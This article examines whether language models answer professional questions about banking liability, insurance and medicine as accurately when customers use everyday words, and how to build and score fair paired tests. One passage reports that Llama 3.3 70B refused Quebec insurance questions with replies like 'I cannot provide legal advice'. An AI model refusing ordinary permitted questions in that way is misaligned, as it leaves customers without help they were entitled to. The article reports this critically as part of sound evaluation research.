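# Do language models stay accurate when customers ask professional questions in everyday words?

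## What changes when a customer asks a professional question in everyday words?

Companies now use language models, which are programs that generate text, to answer customers' questions about bank accounts, insurance policies, public benefits and health. Researchers mostly test these models on questions that professionals wrote in the terms of a statute, a manual or a licensing exam, but customers ask about the same matters in everyday words. If a model gets the professional version right and the everyday version wrong, its test score overstates how well it will serve the public. In results so far, how often this happens varies with the field, the model and the way researchers reword the questions.

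Take two questions about US banking law. The first could come from a compliance exam:

> What is a consumer's maximum liability for unauthorised electronic fund transfers if the loss of the access device is reported within two business days of discovery?

A customer might type this instead:

> My debit card got stolen and someone used it. I told the bank the next day. How much could I lose?

The answer to both is $50 at most under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Under *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, a customer who notifies the bank within two business days of learning about the loss or theft owes $50 or the amount taken before the notice, whichever is less. State law or the account agreement can lower that amount, and the customer owes nothing if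 the bank never made the disclosures the rule requires.

The two questions differ slightly in meaning, and the exam question is the less precise one. Once the bank has sent a statement showing an unauthorised transfer, the customer has 60 days to report it, and after that there is no cap on liability for later transfers. Someone who never reads bank statements could therefore discover a loss months late, report it the same afternoon and still owe far more than $50. The exam wording allows for this case, but the customer's wording rules it out if "the next day" means the day after the theft. It could also mean the day after the spending. A customer who noticed the theft on Monday, saw the first strange payment on Friday and rang the bank on Saturday has missed the deadline for the $50 cap. Most people would read the theft and the spending as one event, and a model should too, though a close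 reading of the rule shows that the difference matters.

### Four kinds of change

Getting from the exam question to the customer's question can involve several edits at once. Studies of everyday wording often mix them.

| Change | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced terms | "debit card" instead of "access device" | Still $50 at most |
| Changed tone | "I'm panicking. My debit card got stolen and someone used it. I told the bank the next day. How much could I lose?" | Still $50 at most |
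| Changed grammar or spelling | "debit card got stole an some1 used it, told the bank next day, how much can i lose" | Still $50 at most |
| Missing facts | "My debit card got stolen and someone used it. How much could I lose?" | Depends on when the customer told the bank |

Replacing "access device" is safe because a debit card is one of several kinds of access device, and the $50 limit applies equally to all of them. *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that publishes the official commentary on the rule, lists debit cards, PINs and telephone transfer codes as access devices.

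Other swaps that sound just as harmless would change the answer, and only someone who knows the rule can tell which ones. "Someone used it" can replace "unauthorised electronic fund transfers" only because the customer has already said that the card was stolen. If she had lent it to a cousin who overspent, the CFPB would hold her fully liable, unless she had already told the bank that the cousin's transfers were no longer authorised. "Money disappeared from my account" is riskier still, because it leaves out the card. When no card or other access device is involved, the $50 and $500 limits do not apply, and a customer who reports the transfer within 60 days of the statement owes nothing.

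Changing a question's tone or spelling does not change the legal facts, so any resulting drop in accuracy is the model's fault. In practice, though, a change of tone tends to add details. Suppose the customer adds, with some embarrassment, that she had written her PIN on the card. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* uses almost exactly this case to explain that negligence does not raise a consumer's liability under Regulation E. The right answer is still $50, but the extra detail gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

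Deleting "the next day" is a different kind of change because it removes the fact that the answer depends on. In an example from the CFPB, a thief takes a card on Monday, and the customer notices that day but doesn't report it until Friday. The thief moves $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. The customer owes $500, made up of $50 from the first transfer and $450 from the second. If the two amounts were swapped, she would owe $150. If she had reported the theft by midnight on Wednesday, she would have owed no more than $50. A model that answers "$50" to the shortened question is guessing, so grading its answer doesn't show much about how well it understands everyday words. Researchers call a question that lacks such a fact underspecified, and these questions need separate tests.

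*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), a medical study, combines several of these changes. Researchers had a language model retell 1,000 patient cases from US medical licensing questions in three "voices", one clinical and two closer to how patients might talk. They acknowledge that the voices differ in register, narrative person, length, added detail and the randomness setting of the model that wrote the retellings. Three physicians checked 300 of the retellings and flagged no omitted or altered facts, so missing facts are an unlikely explanation for any difference in accuracy. Because the other differences occur together, a drop in accuracy between voices would be real but could not be attributed to vocabulary alone.

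### Register, paraphrase and everyday rewrite

Register is the variety of language that suits a situation, such as statutory, clinical or conversational language. Linguists distinguish it from style, which refers to the language habits of a person, group or period. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) draws on corpus linguistics to describe the features of a register as functional, meaning that they appear because they serve a purpose in that setting. For example, the people who drafted the rule needed "access device" as a single term for cards, PINs and phone codes, but a customer whose wallet is missing has no need for such a term.

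AI researchers use the word "register" more freely. *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing* (2026) applies it to African American English and Indian English, and found that the strongest model tested was significantly less accurate on both than on standard English. These are dialects, and their speakers have formal and casual registers like anyone else. The result therefore concerns changed grammar, and a bank can learn little from it about what happens when "debit card" replaces "access device".

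A paraphrase is any rewording that keeps the meaning, whether or not the register changes. Researchers disagree about how much of the meaning it must keep. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) collects definitions that range from the same meaning in different words to sentences that merely appear in similar contexts. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, require only "approximately the same meaning" and list 25 operations that produce it. One is replacing a number with an approximate one, such as changing "at least 23" soldiers to "about 25". Two human judges accepted 95% of such rewordings on average.

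For news reports that standard is fine. For the bank question it would be a disaster. Turn "within two business days" into "within a couple of days" and a customer who discovers the theft on Friday evening may think she has until Sunday. She actually has until the end of Monday if her bank treats Saturday as a business day, and until the end of Tuesday if it does not. (Bhagat and Hovy also give "this Saturday" as a paraphrase of "this weekend", which Regulation E would not forgive either.)

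An everyday rewrite replaces the formal terms in a professional question with ordinary words and keeps the same correct answer. It is stricter than a paraphrase about the answer, which must stay exactly the same, but looser about meaning, which can change slightly. For example, replacing "access device" with "debit card" narrows the meaning, but the rewrite is acceptable because the $50 limit covers both.

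### The vocabulary problem

Customers can ask the same professional question in many different everyday words. *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) studied which words people spontaneously choose for things in five domains related to computer applications. In every domain, the chance that two people favoured the same term was below 20%. The researchers concluded that a system built around one designer's favourite word would fail 80 to 90% of the time in many common situations.

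*Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) reports that people agree on names for computer commands only 7 to 18% of the time. Someone who wants to remove a file might try "delete", "erase", "kill" or "trash". Even accepting 20 synonyms for a single command raised the chance of a match only to about 80%. People also use the same word for different commands. In an application with 25 commands, two people who picked the same word meant the same command only 15% of the time. Similarly, a bank customer who says "My card got stolen" may mean that the card is gone or that somebody copied the number, but the two-day period in Regulation E starts when the customer learns of the loss or theft of the card itself.

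These failure rates probably do not apply to language models. The systems of the 1980s needed the exact word, whereas a language model has learned from its training text that "erase" and "delete" are close in meaning. But customers still vary in the words they choose. A test with one everyday rewrite per question covers only one possible wording, and the next customer will probably use another. Wording can also change within a conversation, since people tend to adopt the terms that a system uses, as Brennan found in experiments with simulated database interfaces.

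### Why the tests use professional wording

Customers can word the same question in many ways, which helps explain why people who build benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) use exams. An exam board has already written the questions and settled the answers, and a program can mark multiple choice in seconds. Free-text answers are much harder to grade. Automatic measures that compare a reply's wording with a reference answer are poor at judging legal correctness, partly because a single "not" can reverse who is liable.

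That last point comes from Beauchemin and Khoury's *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Quebec Insurance* (2026), a good example of the exam approach. They digitised 25 official handbooks that prepare candidates for certification as insurance representatives in Quebec and drew 807 questions from them, each with four options and one answer that the regulator accepts. The handbooks exist only on paper, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Beauchemin and Khoury then tested 51 models both from memory and with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first finds relevant documents and the model then answers from them. OpenAI's o3 scored highest both times, with 76.13% from memory and 78.68% with documents, compared with 28.89% for always choosing option C.

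The sample question is about Armand, a golfer hit on the head by a stray ball. Candidates must pick which of four defences would be irrelevant to the golf club if Armand took legal action. The options include "acceptance of the risks" and "the Good Samaritan". Most of the story is in plain language. A readability formula rates the whole set of questions as only moderately difficult, but such formulas typically measure little more than the length of words and sentences. The task is professional because candidates must consider the accident from the side of the club's defence and know what a defence is. Armand himself would ask whether the club has to pay for his injuries, and he would have no options to choose from.

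An insurer can still use these scores to see roughly which models answer Quebec insurance law questions well when the questions use the proper terms, and how much supplying the right documents can help. With documents, the score of DeepSeek's reasoning model rose from 36.30% to 71.77%. The scores are dated, though, because none of the named versions is later than mid-2025 and much stronger models have come out since.

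The scores are a poor guide to what happens when a customer writes in, because a helpful explanation and a refusal can lower them in much the same way. The prompt told each model that it was a damage insurance agent in Quebec and had to answer with a single letter. With documents added, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.65% to 14.06%. Beauchemin and Khoury trace such drops partly to long, nuanced explanations that their marking program could not read as a letter, but that a customer might have welcomed. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which fell from 61.48% to 0.99%, they point to refusals along the lines of "I cannot provide legal advice", which would be useless to a customer.

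Beauchemin and Khoury chose a search method that compares meanings instead of matching words because laypeople's queries "often lack the precise legal terminology" of regulatory documents. But they tested it only on handbook questions written for exam candidates, none of which use everyday vocabulary, so the 78.68% accuracy doesn't measure how well the system answers customers. Beauchemin and Khoury call the remaining 21% of errors an unacceptable liability in financial advice and want a human to stay involved, which seems right. Customers' questions could produce a higher error rate because their wording is unfamiliar, or a lower one because many are too simple for an exam.

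Beauchemin and Khoury want future tests to include written justifications and conversations of several turns. In law, *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) makes a first attempt at testing the effect of wording. It takes 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a legal benchmark, and distorts them in two ways typical of people who go to court without a lawyer. It describes the exercise as a primer and draws no substantive conclusions from it. To test the effect of wording in Quebec, researchers would have to rewrite the 807 questions in customers' words, check each one against the regulator's answer and run the same models on both versions.

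## How can an everyday rewrite be made into a fair test?

A fair test changes a question's wording without changing its correct answer. Researchers start with professional questions whose answers are settled, list the facts each answer depends on, and write an everyday version that keeps those facts. After someone has checked the rewrites, the researchers give both versions to the same model several times, score the answers, and compare the results question by question, which statisticians call a paired test. A mistake at any step can create a false accuracy gap or hide a real one.

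### Choosing questions and listing facts

The 807 Quebec insurance questions would be a good start, but some, like the one about the golf club's defences, have no everyday version. Researchers have to drop such questions, so their results apply only to the questions that remain.

A fair test should include the questions that a model got wrong in professional wording. If testers keep only the ones it got right, accuracy starts at 100% and can only fall, so even random variation in the answers would look like harm caused by the everyday wording.

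Next, someone who knows the rule lists the facts that the rewrite must keep. For the stolen debit card, these are that the card was lost or stolen, that someone else made transfers without permission, and that the customer told the bank within two business days of learning about the theft. The list should also name any detail that would change the answer if a rewriter added it, such as a bank statement left unread for months. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, fixed a list of this kind for each of 400 hospital cases before rewriting them. The list comes first because anyone who makes it after seeing the rewrite will tend to miss whatever the rewrite left out.

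### Who should write the everyday version?

Using a language model is the cheapest way to produce rewrites. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, paid about $20 for 4,000 rewrites of medical exam material in four registers. The model gets the same instructions for every question, which gives researchers a lot of control over what changes. But the rewrites may not match how patients actually talk. One of the patient versions reads "My dad was told he has right-sided heart failure, what usually causes it?" Many people would have forgotten the "right-sided" part by the time they got home.

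The results may also depend on which model did the rewriting. Mishra and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with a rewriter from a different company. The average effect of register was similar, but the effect nearly vanished for one of the four models they tested. The repeat used only 100 questions, so that difference may be due to chance, but it is a good reason to use more than one rewriter.

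Hiring experts costs much more. For *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, 25 legal annotators worked from 461 Chinese and US court cases and separated what the client believed from what the court found. A program flagged court jargon in the client's words, and a second legal expert reviewed every case. Because experts know which facts matter, the clients they write can be too helpful. For example, a lawyer writing as a bank customer will probably mention the day she reported the theft, but a real customer may leave that out and describe irrelevant details such as the hold music.

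Real customer questions are the most realistic but the hardest to control. Mishra and colleagues included 84 unedited questions from a public health forum and used clinicians' replies to establish the correct answers. The forum covers different topics from the exam, so a drop in performance there could just as easily come from the topics as from the wording. Forum questions also lack a matching version in professional terms. An expert can write one, but then has to decide what the customer meant wherever the question is vague.

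A sensible compromise is to use models for most of the rewrites and add a smaller set of real questions that experts have restated. If the two sets give very different accuracy gaps, the model-written questions are probably unrealistic.

### A ready-made rewriting tool

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an open-source tool from IBM that makes one defined change to a text at a time, chosen from a catalogue of 68. Its register-shift function uses a language model to rewrite a text in a formal, casual, academic, legal or child register. The casual register is closest to how a customer writes. The function could also work in the other direction, turning a real customer's question into a "legal" one for an expert to correct.

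The catalogue also has a function for free paraphrase, which lets the model reword a text without restrictions. Tran warns that this test "is confounded, since paraphrasing can also improve accuracy." A free paraphrase might replace a technical term and also simplify a long sentence. If the new word lowered the model's accuracy by 4 points and the simpler sentence raised it by 4, researchers would see no gap and might conclude that everyday words don't reduce accuracy.

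Register shift is a narrower test, but it has some of the same problem because a casual version usually differs in length and sentence structure too. Tran offers separate functions that change only the vocabulary or only the grammar, and running these as well would help show which change caused a drop in accuracy. None of the functions contains information about Regulation E, so a casual version of the bank question could easily make the deadline unclear. Researchers should also publish the exact versions they used, because a language model does the rewriting and the same request can produce different text each time.

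### How rewrites go wrong

The most obvious failure is a lost condition. A rewrite of the bank question that drops "the next day", for example, leaves it underspecified.

Rewriters can also make a question easier. For example, "I told the bank the next day, so I was within the deadline" states a conclusion the model should have to work out. Multiple-choice options that keep their professional wording give a less visible hint, because they contain the formal terms that the rewrite removed from the question. Rewording the options as well solves this, but someone then has to check four more texts per question.

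Everyday versions also tend to be longer than the originals. In Chinese, the median length of Xia's cases rose from 116 characters in the neutral version to 191 in a very polite one. The amount of editing affects the answers even when the edits are harmless. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) used harmless paraphrases that changed between 5% and 60% of a medical text. As the amount of editing increased, the share of answers that changed on whether the patient could manage at home rose from 6% to 14%. Length can also reveal which answer is correct. The rewriter that Mishra and colleagues used tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones, and a program that only counted words could rank a correct answer above a wrong one 60 to 77% of the time.

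Some test questions contain a deliberate mistake. A customer might write "I kept my PIN on the card, so I know I have to pay for everything", and the test is whether the model corrects her. A rewriter trying to be helpful may fix the mistake before the model sees it. To discourage this, Mishra and colleagues showed their rewriting model examples in which wrong answers stayed wrong after rewriting.

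### Checking the rewrites

Automatic similarity scores are poor at catching these failures. Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, made 373 small edits to sentences from Quebec statutes, most of which reversed the legal effect, for example by changing "must" to "may". On a scale from an identical sentence (0%) to an unrelated one (100%), the edits moved the scores of seven standard similarity measures by only 2 to 4%. They moved the score of a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another by 67%, though Baral cautions that the model's training data probably contained many edits of this kind.

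A general language model acting as judge moved 37% of the way. It was also inconsistent, giving an average of 4.7 out of 10 when "must" became "may" and 8.0 when "may" became "must", although both change the law. Part of the trouble was that the marking scheme deducted one point per error, so a clause with the opposite meaning kept most of its marks. The same judge was much stricter when given a plainer instruction. For everyday rewrites, it probably makes sense to skip overall scores and check each item on the fact list, such as whether the customer still reports the theft within two business days. A rewrite that fails on any item would go back for revision.

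The judge should come from a different model family than the rewriter, since models in the same family may share blind spots. But outside judges can disagree with each other. When Mishra and colleagues had two of them check 300 rewrites of wrong answers, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano rejected 120 and xAI's Grok 4.3 rejected one. The main result hardly changed whichever judge they followed. The choice of judge might matter more in a legal test, because losing one condition in a rewrite can change the answer.

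Mixing some bad rewrites in with the good ones shows how strict a judge is. Tran did something similar by including edits that deliberately changed the content. The judge rated 15% of these as having the same meaning as the original, compared with 67% of the edits meant to be harmless. These rates are rough because they come from only six source texts. The judge also accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France", which suggests that a person should read at least a sample of the rewrites.

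Human reviewers need clear instructions as well. Baral reanalysed ratings from five law students, who scored 297 simplified insurance clauses for legal meaning on a ten-point scale. For 63% of the clauses, the highest and lowest ratings were at least six points apart. Three of the students were far more generous than the other two. It is better to have a human expert answer the everyday version without seeing the original. If a banking lawyer reads only the customer's message and arrives at $50, the rewrite has kept the facts needed to answer the question.

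### Asking more than once

Models can give different answers to the same question, even with their randomness setting at zero. Xia asked every question three times at that setting. GPT-6.2 Astra gave the same leading diagnosis all three times in 95.1% of cases, and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol did so in 79.8%. This variation is the noise baseline. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), a paper on detecting damage from changes that make models cheaper to run, also reports that answers often flip even when the model is unchanged.

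Researchers therefore need to know how many flips to expect when the wording stays the same. If 8% of questions flip on a repeat, then 9% after an everyday rewrite is mostly noise. But noise should flip about as many questions from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so it explains a high flip rate better than a large accuracy gap. When researchers combine the repeats, they should produce one result per question, such as an average or a majority vote, because asking 500 questions three times still tests only 500 questions.

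Repeating the same question can't by itself show whether everyday words cause a drop in accuracy or whether any rewording would. Yang and colleagues found that changing the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answers in 14.9% of cases, while a control that paraphrased a single sentence changed them in 14.1%. With rates this close, the first result is weak evidence of gender bias. In a separate experiment on two Llama models, 14 of 24 comparisons showed an effect larger than the variation between repeats. Twelve of those 14 effects disappeared when compared with paraphrases that changed a similar share of the text.

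The control is a second professional version of the question that changes about as many words as the everyday version does. If accuracy falls 3 points on both versions, everyday vocabulary isn't the cause. A bank's customers would get the same wrong answers whatever the cause, but the bank would need to know the cause to fix the problem.

### Scoring the answers

When customers write in plain words, models tend to reply in plain words, and a program that looks for professional terms will then mark correct answers wrong. If the answer key requires "liability" and "$50", for example, the program will reject "You'd be on the hook for fifty bucks at most", which is correct but contains neither. These errors occur mostly in the everyday half of the test, so they create a false accuracy gap, and adding questions only makes that gap look more certain. With keyword scoring, Xia found an apparent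 6.85-point loss of clinical facts, although the diagnostic accuracy of the leading models barely changed.

Exact matching is stricter still. In *SanSi* (2026), which tests a new model design, "Dr. Socrates (1935)" was marked wrong because the answer key had only "Dr. Socrates". A model used as a grader accepted 95.6% of answers that contained the right answer plus extra words. Asking for a single letter doesn't solve the problem. Liu and Meng found in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse* that rewording a request can make small models reply in conversational prose even when the original task called for a bare label.

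These errors can be much larger than any plausible effect of wording. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from one model's responses to a set of maths problems, and accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) reports that extra training produced a 50-point gain on a test of Bangladeshi law when a program looked for the answer in a set format. The gain was only 3 points when the researchers scored the options directly, because the training had taught the model the answer format.

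A fair scorer checks the answer for the decision, here a maximum of $50, and accepts any wording of it. A person should also grade a sample from each half of the test to see whether the automatic scorer makes more mistakes on the everyday half.

### Comparing the pairs

Suppose a model answers 500 paired questions. (These numbers are invented.) It gets 450 right in professional wording and 435 in everyday wording, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, an accuracy gap of 3 points. Pairing the answers gives this table:

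| | Everyday version right | Everyday version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Professional version right** | 420 | 30 |
| **Professional version wrong** | 15 | 35 |

The gap is 3 points, but 45 answers flip, which is 9% of the questions. The 15 gains offset half of the 30 losses in the overall score, but they don't help a customer who asks one of the 30 questions. Singh found the same pattern in published comparisons between language models and their compressed versions, which are cheaper to run. Accuracy was identical before and after compression in 145 of these comparisons, but in 128 of them the compressed model got different questions right.

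McNemar's test uses only the flips. If wording had no effect on accuracy, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and 45 flips would split roughly 22 to 23. The actual split is 30 to 15. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares answers to the same prompts in Chinese and English, gives the formula without a continuity correction. Square the difference between the two kinds of flip and divide by their total:

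(30 − 15)² / (30 + 15) = 225 / 45 = 5.0

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.025). *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) also describes a later correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring. This gives a test statistic of 4.36 and a p-value of about 0.037, still below the usual cutoff of 0.05. If the researchers had treated the paired halves as separate sets of questions, they would have got a p-value of about 0.14 and probably reported no effect.

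The observed gap of 3 percentage points has a standard error of 1.33 points, which is the square root of (45 − 15²/500), divided by 500. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed gap, from about 0.4 to 5.6 points. The interval excludes zero, so the gap is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the true gap could be anything from trivial to nearly twice the observed one.

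### Showing that a gap is small

If a company would accept a gap of less than 3 points, it needs an equivalence test to show that its model meets that standard. The usual method runs two one-sided tests, one to show that the everyday version is less than 3 points worse and the other to show that it is less than 3 points better. As Singh explains, passing both at the 5% level is the same as having the whole 90% confidence interval within 3 points of zero. In the example, that interval runs from 0.8 to 5.2 points, so the model fails. The researchers have shown that a gap exists, but not that it is smaller than 3 points.

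Failing to find a difference doesn't prove equivalence either. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* used 100 questions. With the flip rates from the example, a test of that size would have 6 losses and 3 gains, and McNemar's statistic would be 1.0, far from significant. The 95% interval for the drop in accuracy would run from about −3 to 9 points, so someone who reported "no effect" could be missing a 9-point drop.

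A gap can also be real and still count as small. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used McNemar's test and found differences between the languages for four models. None of the differences was larger than 4.8 points, and all four models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. The invented model would also pass with that margin.

The result depends on the margin, so researchers have to set it before they see the data and justify their choice. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because that was only about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. For customer questions, the number of people affected seems a better guide. A 3-point gap in accuracy means 3,000 more wrong answers per 100,000 questions, which may be tolerable for questions about opening hours but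 is hard to defend for questions about fraud liability. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none with a numerical margin set in advance.

Singh also gives a formula for how many questions a test needs, based on the flip rate and the margin. For 9% flips, a 3-point margin and no true gap, it gives 619 questions for what Singh calls 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing. That is too few, because the model has to pass two one-sided tests, and an 80% chance of passing each gives it only about a 60% chance of passing both. An 80% chance of passing both takes about 860 questions, or about 1,930 if the margin is 2 points. If the true gap is 3 points, adding questions won't make it possible to show that the gap is smaller.

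If researchers ran McNemar's test on each of 51 models, the number Beauchemin and Khoury compared, two or three could show a "significant" gap by luck alone. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compares six models on 1,497 shared questions and argues that researchers should correct for the number of comparisons as well as pair the questions. The analysis also groups related questions. A model that misunderstands "access device" may get ten Regulation E questions wrong for the same reason, and counting them as ten independent failures would overstate the evidence.

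## How much accuracy does rewording alone cost, and why?

Ordinary paraphrases serve as the control for everyday rewrites. In two tests published in 2025, they lowered accuracy by about 5 to 10 points, mostly on small models. In a more careful test from September 2026, they caused almost no loss.

### What ordinary paraphrase costs

In the largest test, reported in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions, leaving the answer options unchanged. The questions came from six benchmarks and cover school science, common sense, reading comprehension and academic subjects such as law. The 34 models tested ranged from the tiny BLOOM 560M to Mistral Large from November 2024, and GPT-4o mini was the only closed one.

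Average accuracy was about 59% on the original questions and 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. These figures cover slightly different sets of questions, so the 5-point drop is approximate. It probably understates the drop for models that can do the task, because six of the 34 models scored 24%, about what guessing gives with four options, and rewording can't push accuracy much below that level. Without those six, the average drop would be nearer 6 points.

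Rewording the questions barely changed the ranking of the models. On every benchmark, the rank correlation between scores on the original and reworded questions was above 0.9, where 1 means an identical order. That suggests a company can use published scores to choose between a strong model and a weak one, even if those scores are too high. The correlation is less helpful for choosing between models with similar scores, because the models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and small changes can't disturb a ranking that spread out.

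Individual answers changed more often than one would expect from the averages. Models gave at least two different answers across the six wordings for 15 to 30% of questions. Lunardi and colleagues always took the model's most probable answer, so the changes didn't come from random sampling. The figure is higher than a flip rate would be, because six wordings give more chances for a change than two and some changes are from one wrong answer to another.

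*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) reports similar or larger drops in two 7-billion-parameter models. The test used about 300 questions from each half of ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. Mistral-7B fell from 84% to 74% on the easy half and from 75% to 69% on the hard half. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90% to 84% and from 89% to 83%. Some answers went from wrong to right after rewording, but more went from right to wrong.

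Flawed paraphrases may explain part of the drop in accuracy in both tests. Navarro Carranza had each model rewrite the questions for the other one, and a manual inspection found rewrites that added or left out information. Lunardi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to avoid negations, which is awkward for a question like "Which of these is not a mammal?" They judged the paraphrases mainly from the pattern of the models' answers and left manual checks for later.

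Accuracy seems to fall much less when the rewrites are better. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) tested five open models, including the same Qwen2.5-7B, on 200 questions from the hard half of ARC. Each question had two rewrites. A program checked the rewrites for lost details, and the researchers read some of them. When the models answered with a letter, Qwen scored 90% on the originals and 91% on the rewrites, and the other four models' scores also changed by no more than 1 point. On 200 maths problems, the changes ranged from a 4-point loss to a 4-point gain. The samples are small, and Navarro Carranza ran a compressed version of Qwen on different ARC questions, but the contrast suggests that questions damaged in rewriting caused much of the earlier drop.

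### Changes in business tasks

Customers rarely ask multiple-choice questions, so it also helps to test models on business tasks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications* (January 2026), Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues tested 11 models on tasks such as summarising support chats and answering questions from supplied documents. They used GPT 4.1 to generate the material from 420 IT problems.

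The researchers first ran the same prompts twice to measure how much the replies varied without any edits. They then made small edits to the prompts' spacing, spelling, punctuation, capital letters, phrasing or tone. GPT 4.1 judged whether each reply had changed in content and, for most tasks, whether its quality had changed too. The table gives the share of replies in which both content and quality changed, which is 100 minus the researchers' robustness score.

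| Model | Identical prompt | After small edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT 5 Mini | 6.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT 5 Nano | 7.1% | 14.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2% | 23.9% |
| Average of all 11 models | 5.7% | 14.5% |

On average, small edits changed 8.8 percentage points more replies than repeating the same prompt did. This figure is closer to a flip rate with the noise baseline subtracted than to a loss of accuracy, because replies that improved also count as changed. The average pools all the edits, so it can't separate the effect of a paraphrase from that of a stray space. Reordering sections of the prompt had about twice the effect, at 18 points. A company can avoid that problem by keeping its template fixed, but it can't control how customers write.

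### When only the terminology changes

Most tests of rewording change technical terms and sentence structure together. In *From Canonical to Complex*, Geißler, Bien and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately, using 33 undergraduate thermodynamics questions. They degraded the questions in three ways, each at two levels of severity, and asked GPT-4o every version ten times.

| What changed | Original | Moderate damage | Severe damage |
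|---|---|---|---|
| Technical terms | 52% | 53% | 49% |
| Spelling and punctuation | 52% | 52% | 41% |
| Clarity and accuracy | 52% | 40% | 43% |

The 3-point drop from severely damaged terminology is one question out of 33. The reported error of about 1.5 points per score covers only the variation between runs, not the choice of questions. The result is not good evidence that replacing technical terms lowers accuracy, but a test this small could easily miss a drop that would matter to a bank.

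The rewrites also distorted the questions more than a fair test should allow. One original asks which process of an ideal gas leaves two quantities unchanged while the total free energy of the gas and its surroundings falls. In the severe version, this becomes a "gas step" in which "the energy change overall is negative for everything". This version drops the word "ideal", which the answer depends on, and adds a condition that is physically impossible because the total energy of a system and its surroundings can't fall. If GPT-4o gets only one more question wrong after rewrites like this, terminology seems to matter little here. However, the severe version keeps some of the mathematical symbols, which may have given GPT-4o enough to work with, and a question about a stolen debit card has no such symbols.

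Vague sentences reduced accuracy more than everyday terms did, and a much larger analysis suggests the same. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues at the bank J.P. Morgan (2026) studied 369,837 questions. The questions came from 13 public datasets of trivia, reading comprehension and exams, not from the bank's customers, although the researchers call them real-world queries. A 2024 version of GPT-4o answered six paraphrases of each question, and the researchers sorted the questions into three risk groups by how many of the six answers were wrong. They then estimated how features of the original question related to its risk group.

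A question that lacked specifics had 2.38 times the odds of being in a riskier group. For example, if a specific question had a 20% chance of being in the riskiest group, an otherwise similar vague one would have about a 37% chance. Convoluted clauses multiplied the odds by 1.76. Rare words multiplied them by only 1.10, and belonging to a specialist domain made almost no difference. On this evidence, "My card got stolen and someone used it" should be about as safe as the regulatory wording and safer than "Something's wrong with my card."

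These are correlations, and vague questions may be harder for other reasons. Several of the features also overlap. For example, convoluted clauses were associated with more errors, but a larger number of clauses was associated with fewer. Editing any one feature therefore may not change the error rate by the estimated amount.

### Memorised test wording

Models may lose accuracy on paraphrased questions because they saw the original questions and answers during training. A model could then recall the answer when the wording is the original, but would have to work it out when the question is paraphrased. Lunardi and colleagues suspected this because more models tended to lose accuracy on older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak into training data. However, they had only six benchmarks, and the correlation was weak (−0.33) and not statistically significant.

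Opoku and Banahene designed CleanScore to test whether memorised wording helps models. Besides the 400 public questions and their rewrites, they wrote 100 new questions that no model could have seen, and rewrote those too. The new questions show how much rewording changes the score when models can't have memorised the original wording. If memorisation helps, the score should drop more on the public questions.

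None of the five models showed a clear advantage on the public wording. In the main run, the differences ranged from 2.5 points in favour of the rewrites to 4.5 points in favour of the originals. However, the audit's rule for declaring an advantage was so strict that in simulations it detected a real 10-point advantage only 5 to 11% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that no advantage exists.

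The researchers then deliberately trained four small models on 100 of the maths questions. Compared with questions left out of training, accuracy rose by 25 points on the exact wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. About three quarters of the benefit carried over to the new wording, although the uncertainty interval runs from half to slightly more than all of it. A test that compares the two wordings would show only the remaining 6 points. For one model, StableLM, the gain was larger on the paraphrases, so the same test would have shown a difference in the wrong direction.

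In one model, rewording the multiple-choice science questions did not expose the leak. Accuracy rose by 49 points on the original questions and 51 points on the reworded ones, because the rewrites kept the answer options and the model had memorised the text of the correct option. When the researchers reworded the options as well, the gain fell to 24 points.

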